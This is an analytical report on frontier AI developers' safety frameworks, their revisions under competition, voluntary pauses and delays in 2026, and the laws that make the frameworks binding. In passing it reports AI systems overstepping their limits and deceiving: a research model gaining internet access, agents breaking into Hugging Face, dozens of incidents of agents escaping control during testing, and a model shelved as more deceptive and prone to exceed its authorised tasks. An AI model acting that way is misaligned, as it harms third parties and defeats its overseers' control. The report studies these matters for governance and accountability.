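*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), written for the non-profit SaferAI, scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators and companies have had decades to learn from accidents. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

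The researchers acknowledge that a young industry would score badly against nuclear power however hard it tried, so they also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best of its competitors on each criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median score.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best competitor on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
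| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, meaning who decides, who advises and who checks, even though this part needs the least new science. Nobody knows how to calculate the chance that a model escapes its developer's control, but any company can appoint a senior risk officer or ask its internal auditors to review the framework. Only Anthropic described a risk officer's role in detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

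The thresholds were weak too. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. In the invented framework above, this would mean replacing "two successes out of 20" with "a serious ability to attack networks". If safeguards were missing, companies often committed only that they "may consider" a pause, and it was unclear who would decide.

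Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better understood as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold companies accountable. This matters more now that laws in California and the EU refer to the frameworks. Like Wang and colleagues, they scored documents, and they note that a company may do more or less than it writes down. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

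The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, assesses developers' conduct more broadly. For its summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The evidence included published policies, safety tests and a company survey. However, the experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential.

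Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- to F, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first overall with 2.66 out of 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of these three, only DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so its low grade reflects poor safety practice but not a broken promise.

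The index credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but says the frameworks "have weak teeth". Several of its criticisms concern who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. xAI's framework has a threshold and a test, but no procedure connects a breached threshold to the decision to release a model.

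The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

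## How AI safety commitments changed under competition

Reviewers have accused four developers of retreating from pledges to pause. Anthropic's retreat is the easiest to follow because the company publishes every version of its policy and logs the changes.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first framework of its kind from any developer. It tied stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to more dangerous capabilities. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund write that the company presented the policy as a public promise to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place.

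When Anthropic made the promise in 2023, it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened this exception to cover ordinary competitors. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though it said it would also press the US government to act.

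Anthropic also loosened smaller rules that it had trouble keeping. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and the company extended the interval to six months. Tests in one area did not establish the required safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale, and the company replaced the requirement with a looser one. The lapses were minor, and few companies would have published them. Anthropic also promised to track its compliance better.

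The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists nine versions.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for competitors; tests every six months; less detailed safeguard requirements |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds; no more promise to write the next level's tests in advance |
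| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No promise to pause alone; company plans separated from advice to the industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | New definition of automated AI research; a reminder that the company may still pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust can ask for outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
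| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower definition of automated AI research; complete risk reports go to at least 200 staff, not to everyone with regular clearance |

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a table comparing what the company will do regardless of its rivals' actions with what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two sometimes differ widely. For a model that could help expert teams develop new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, but it recommends that the industry have security strong enough to keep state-backed thieves from stealing the model. Anthropic had previously set that standard for itself.

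Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it added some duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskier ones it uses internally. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls public targets and "not hard commitments".

An appendix covers competitors, and it works the opposite way to an ordinary competitor clause. Instead of letting Anthropic loosen its safeguards when rivals fall behind, it obliges the company to tighten them in certain conditions:

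- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

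If Anthropic and two rivals were a few months apart, and one rival had strong safeguards while the other had almost none, Anthropic would have no duty to delay. It would lack a clear lead, and not all its competitors would be careful. A promise to pause would matter most in this kind of race.

The duties to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic has rewritten that threshold twice since February. Under version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

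The company's illustration of a doubled pace assumes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In July Anthropic considered a case in which a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, since two years of threefold gains also make nine, but no faster than the year before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because such a trend might well continue at the same speed. That is a defensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it also pushes back the point at which the company's commitment to delay would apply.

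The appendix now adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. This creates no obligation, because any company may pause its work whenever it likes.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the old policy with several results. To meet its third safety level, which it activated in May 2025, the company built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and governments drew on the frameworks in writing laws.

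It gives three reasons for retreating. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The US government had lost interest in safety rules. And one company might be unable to reach the higher levels, since the research organisation RAND considers the strongest grade of security for model weights "currently not possible".

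The collective-action argument for these changes is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Whether the argument works depends on how a careful company affects its rivals. Suppose two careless developers each carry a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 10%, and Anthropic joins them with a risk of 1%. If its example and research cut each rival's risk to 4%, the total falls to 9%. If the extra competition makes the rivals hurry and raises their risk to 6% each, the total rises to 13%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in a later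 essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The difficulty with the tests was real too, and it arose just before the rewrite. The old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals once that model could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. It did publish a report on the model's sabotage risks, which covers some of what the required explanation would have covered.

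Williams and Freund point out that the old rule also discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its pause commitment was firmer than it was. Dropping the commitment probably broke no literal promise, because the old text contained an exception. But the exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the rule was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments."

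The Seoul commitments make the charge harder to answer. Anthropic signed them, and they include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose severe risks the company cannot control, with no exception for what competitors do. Each company chooses its own thresholds, but Williams and Freund note that Anthropic could now publish a Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptably high and still justify going ahead.

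Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than GovAI, were rather negative at first but came to a more positive view. They see three choices for a company in Anthropic's position: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time comes, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last because using the exception would reward the company for arguing that its extra risk was small. They also value the Risk Reports because no other developer explains its decisions to proceed in a structured way.

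They raise nearly as many concerns. A pause would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious, and a report will get less attention. Other developers could weaken their commitments as Anthropic did without publishing similar reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for safety work or board approval for releasing very capable models.

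The three choices leave out a smaller promise, such as a time-limited pause. Nine months later, Anthropic showed that it could manage one.

The rule shaped Anthropic's conduct while compliance was affordable. The company says it met the third safety level "at reasonable costs". It dropped its promise to pause when it expected the next levels to cost far more, before any model had tested that promise. Nobody outside the company could prevent this, so the promise did not bind it in the cases that matter most.

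### What other developers say about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

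Google DeepMind's clause is looser than OpenAI's and sets no similar conditions. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presents the safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. A year later, Anthropic made much the same distinction between what it recommends to the industry and what it commits to do itself, and explained it at greater length.

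Meta's February 2025 framework bases its thresholds on whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, so a model can pass if existing tools already give a criminal the same help. xAI has less to weaken because its framework never linked breaching a threshold to the decision to release a model.

In September 2026 OpenAI was still rating models under its Preparedness Framework, although Axios had reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

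These clauses have a sensible rationale. The invented framework from the previous section requires filters that stop 95% of attack requests. If a rival offers an equally good hacking model whose filters stop only 60%, criminals will use that model instead, and the stricter filters will protect few people. OpenAI's clause could then allow the requirement to drop to, say, 70%.

Any developer can cite the same careless rival to justify loosening its rules, so one company can free all the others from theirs. This justification also fails when the careful developer has the better model, because criminals then have a reason to prefer it. Only OpenAI's clause addresses this directly, with a test of whether overall risk would rise.

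### Stops and delays in 2026

In late 2026 the two leading American developers slowed down several times, at some cost to themselves.

| When | Company | What it did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause of some training | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its next model was dangerously good at hacking |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
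| Late September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced that its next training run would start at least six weeks late | Its own higher standard for security and alignment |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a hold on general releases of new frontier models | Filters against misuse that needed improvement |

OpenAI paused training twice, both times after incidents. In its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company also cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety work.

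On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model. The rating meant that Astra, given the right tools, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said the rating required stronger safeguards, and it had launched the model by 11 September. This is the clearest case of a framework working in the intended order, from threshold to safeguards to release. But OpenAI ran the process itself and took a few weeks at most to decide that its own safeguards were good enough.

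The September pause came after a research model got onto the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. During the pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases, the structured arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal.

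A pause after an incident is weak evidence that promises constrain companies. An airline would ground its planes after a crash even if it had promised nothing, because a second crash would be ruinous and everyone is watching. OpenAI may also have given up less than it seemed to, because a training pause can free up chips for customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that the company was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Still, the pauses show that a leading developer can stop its most advanced work for nearly two weeks without losing its position.

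### Delays that nothing forced

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because a test result prompted it. The company had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, and Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so OpenAI seems to have lost a month or two. The decision is more impressive because other companies could not have known about the problem without a leak. It is still unclear whether OpenAI shelved the model to meet its standards or because it would have sold poorly, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions either.

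In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. He said that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that he wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 staff are moving to safety work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to help build the next.

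Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the January run can start with better methods than a November run would have had.

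The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes to require by law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

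These are uncertain outputs of one model, from a group that wants AI research paused as soon as possible. They also leave out the main purpose of the delay, which is security. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft without postponing any capability. But they are good evidence against the idea that Anthropic has slowed the technology itself by anything close to six weeks.

Other critics were harsher. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposals to a car slowing from 90 to 50 km/h near a cliff in fog. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the 50 to 85. He optimistically assumed that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts to improve itself, so the waits would add up to 84 days. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned Amodei's motives, because Anthropic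 was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when he first called for a slowdown. A leader does gain from a shared slowdown, since its lead lasts longer, but that motive explains the November delay less well because Anthropic slowed down without its rivals.

The delay is good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted in November 2026, but poor evidence that a promise constrains them, because the RSP did not require it. They could have started the run on time without breaking any rule, and they can start the next one early. Amodei describes the measures as voluntary first steps that he hopes "to formalize over time". He also kept a promise from September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and has since started working with such evaluators.

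### What the companies say would bind them

The people who build these models mostly agree with the collective action argument. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to help develop ways to slow all of them. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui thought agreement would be hard to reach.

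Statements like this are easy to make, and a company that wants to keep going can always say that it would stop if the others did. Williams and Freund argued in the spring that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic campaign harder for it. In his November essay, Amodei partly addressed their argument by proposing a law that would require outside testing and let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

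OpenAI has proposed shared limits that would rise in steps. Each developer would have to show that its safeguards work before exceeding the next limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage and wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model. It has not yet said where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check.

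## Laws that hold AI developers to their own safety frameworks

Amodei and OpenAI are asking for rules that do not exist yet. Current laws mostly let each company set its own standard. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and can fine those that do not follow their own. New York will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union has similar but stricter rules.

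These laws make a developer's voluntary pledge binding without legislators having to set its terms. If a developer's framework says its filter will stop 95% of attack requests, for example, the law requires the developer to meet that figure.

Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning behind this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law. The companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they write detailed ones early, but waiting leaves the public exposed. Disclosure is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later.

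Politics also mattered, because both states' legislatures first passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill that banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it lacked "adequate specificity" and signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewritten version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's later law.

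### What the three laws require

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if they earn over $500 million a year | The same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who sees it | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where safety requires it |
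| What counts as a breach | Not publishing a framework, not following it, or misleading people about it | Much the same | Failing to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

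An "operation" is one arithmetic step in training, so the number of operations roughly measures how much computing power went into a model. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one and applies regardless of the developer's revenue.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a developer's framework to cover, among other topics, how it sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside reviewers, how it protects its model weights, and how it handles the risks of models that only its own staff use. The statute sets no minimum standard for any of these. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious incidents. According to the California Legislature's digest, these incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders will not normally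 see them.

An analysis by the California Legislature confirms the central point, that a developer which "fails to comply with its own AI framework" faces a penalty. Only the state attorney general can seek one. The bill lost some force on the way to passage. Among the changes that another analysis by the California Legislature lists, legislators:

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
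- excused false statements made in good faith, if they were reasonable in the circumstances;
- narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- made the risk assessments of internally used models confidential.

New York's penalties shrank by the same proportion, from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. In exchange, New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and California has no equivalent. The office could make vague duties more precise without another vote of the legislature.

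Illinois has since enacted its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and defends mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply whatever a company's own safety framework contains. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their systems. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, each signatory commits to write a framework, define tiers of risk, decide in advance which tiers are unacceptable, and hold back any model that falls into an unacceptable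 tier.

Signing the code is optional. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission in other ways that it complies with the act. The Commission cannot fine a signatory just for breaking the code, but a signatory that ignores the code loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the act.

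The EU fine is much larger. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. However, the Commission could not impose these fines before August 2026, so its enforcement record is at most four months long.

### The first alleged breach

California's law was five weeks old when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop the models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The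 Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that its tests had found no such ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on approximate ones. The Midas Project answered that an older, weaker OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

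The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Still, the dispute previews how these cases will go. In contract disputes between companies, courts often interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it. SB 53 contains no such rule, so a developer can write an unclear sentence in its framework, explain what it meant once its compliance is questioned, and have a plausible defence.

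### Loosening a framework before it binds

If the hypothetical developer described earlier released its model with filters that stop 94% of attack requests instead of the promised 95%, it would break its own framework, and California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

But suppose the developer lowers the requirement to 90% on 1 March and releases the model on 2 March. It has followed its framework, even though releasing the same model with the same filters would have been a violation under the old requirement. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It therefore has until 31 March to tell the public, and customers might use the model for four weeks before outsiders learn that the requirement was lowered.

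SB 53 allows a developer to replace its safety framework with a less strict one without anyone's permission. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law as requiring a company to have a voluntary plan of its choice, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". New York's rewritten act treats changes the same way.

The EU gives developers less room to change their frameworks. A signatory to the code must record in a changelog how and why it changed its framework, and must give the AI Office the new version within five working days. More importantly, the duty to reduce systemic risk still applies. If 90% is too low to control the risk, the developer is in breach of the act even if it amended its framework correctly and on time. It is unclear whether the AI Office can judge this as well as the company can.

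American developers can also choose which document becomes binding. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later, the company removed its promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

Making safety frameworks legally enforceable may make them vaguer. A developer that promises 95% can be fined for reaching 94%, but it is very hard to prove that a developer has broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards". Breaking a precise promise risked only embarrassment before 2026, but company lawyers now have a reason to remove the numbers. Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds were already vague before SB 53 took effect.

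The state laws still improve on a voluntary pledge. Shell could loosen a climate target in small print, but a developer that weakens its framework has to publish the change and justify it, and the attorney general can act if the justification is misleading.

### When a sanctioned promise can beat a rule

Game theory offers a case for punishing broken promises instead of bad conduct in general. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, 2022) models developers racing to dominate a market. Each developer can work safely or take risks. Risk-takers move faster, but a disaster may wipe out their gains. In the model, penalising all risk-taking can leave society worse off when the danger is small. Letting developers choose whether to bind themselves, and penalising only those who break their word, produced good results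 at every level of risk in a short race.

A simplified version with two developers shows why. The prize is worth 100, and two careful developers split it. A risk-taker finishes 1.5 times as fast, which makes the prize worth 150. A careful developer wins nothing when competing against a risk-taker. The table gives average winnings after accounting for the chance of disaster.

| Chance of disaster for a risk-taker | Both careful | Both take risks | Risk-taker against a careful rival |
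|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 each | 37.5 each | 75 and 0 |
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 and 0 |

When risk-taking carries a 50% chance of disaster, two developers win 50 each if both are careful and 37.5 each if both take risks. But either can raise its winnings to 75 by taking risks while the other is careful, so a pledge without a penalty collapses. A fine on all risk-taking prevents this. When the chance of disaster is 20%, though, the same fine lowers each developer's winnings from 60 to 50.

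The developers could sign an agreement to be careful that takes effect only if both sign. Anyone who signs and then cheats would be fined more than 25. If the risk is 50%, both will sign, because 50 is better than 37.5. If it is 20%, neither will sign, and both keep their 60. They reach the better outcome in both cases, and the regulator doesn't need to know how dangerous the technology is. This is an advantage because nobody can measure the danger well.

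The result depends heavily on the assumption that only the developer that took the risk loses anything in a disaster. In the 20% case, risk-taking raises the pair's combined winnings from 100 to 120. A 20% chance of doing more than 100 worth of damage to everyone else would cancel that gain, but the developers would still refuse to sign. People worry about frontier AI mainly because it could harm outsiders, so this assumption is the hardest to carry over.

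The fine also has to exceed what a company gains by cheating, and someone has to notice the cheating. SB 53's fines are small compared with what a company could gain. The smallest companies covered by the law's main duties have revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. Detection depends on the company's disclosures, on groups like the Midas Project, and on whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects.

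Finally, a developer that signs the agreement in the model commits to fixed terms. SB 53 in effect requires every large developer to sign, since each must publish a safety framework. But the developer decides what its framework contains and can rewrite it at any time, so one that would rather not commit can publish a weak framework. The EU code is closer to the model because companies can decline to sign it and its terms are the same for every signatory. Unlike in the model, though, a company that declines is still bound by the EU AI Act.

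### California's suit against OpenAI

When California took a developer to court, it relied on much older laws than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its civil code on public nuisance, but not SB 53.

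California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, the state argues that no one with a computer on the internet should have to pay to protect themselves from a company's experiments.

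In its opening allegations, the state describes conduct close to what SB 53 punishes, where a company breaks its own rules and misleads people about it. But the older laws have some advantages. A deception claim can rest on anything OpenAI told its customers, so the state does not have to show that a particular line in a framework was binding and unambiguous. Under the older laws, a court can also order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, while SB 53 provides only for a penalty.

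Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants such orders, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person misled, and 400 violations at $2,500 would reach the SB 53 maximum of $1 million.

The complaint also shows how much a disclosure system depends on what the company chooses to report. According to the state, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. The state also accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with public blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

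Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not money. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that the practice cost them money or property, and they cannot sue under SB 53.

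In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that has just had a public disaster has little to lose by asking for a tougher rule that would also bind its rivals.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

For most of the past year the federal government was more interested in removing state AI laws than in adding to them. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot itself repeal a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

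In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national requirements for risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill would roughly extend SB 53 nationwide and add independent audits.

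The summer's incidents changed the argument. On 16 September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked that the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory safety standards, and that Congress leave states free to go further. They rejected the premise of laws like SB 53, writing that companies cannot be trusted to set the rules that protect the public.

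By early December, three serious proposals were before Congress, and none would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Who decides what is safe enough |
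|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve a model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government, which sets safety standards that models must meet |

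The FRONTIER Act is closest to the state laws, though its power to block a model goes well beyond anything in SB 53. The MONITOR Act creates a licence, and the official who grants or refuses it has to apply some safety test that the company did not write. The SAFE AI Act sets standards directly. Under either the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act, the hypothetical developer could not make its release compliant by changing 95% to 90% in its own framework, because that framework would no longer be the test.

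The SAFE AI Act would also regulate conduct that no framework law covers. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which could effectively ban fully automated AI research. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

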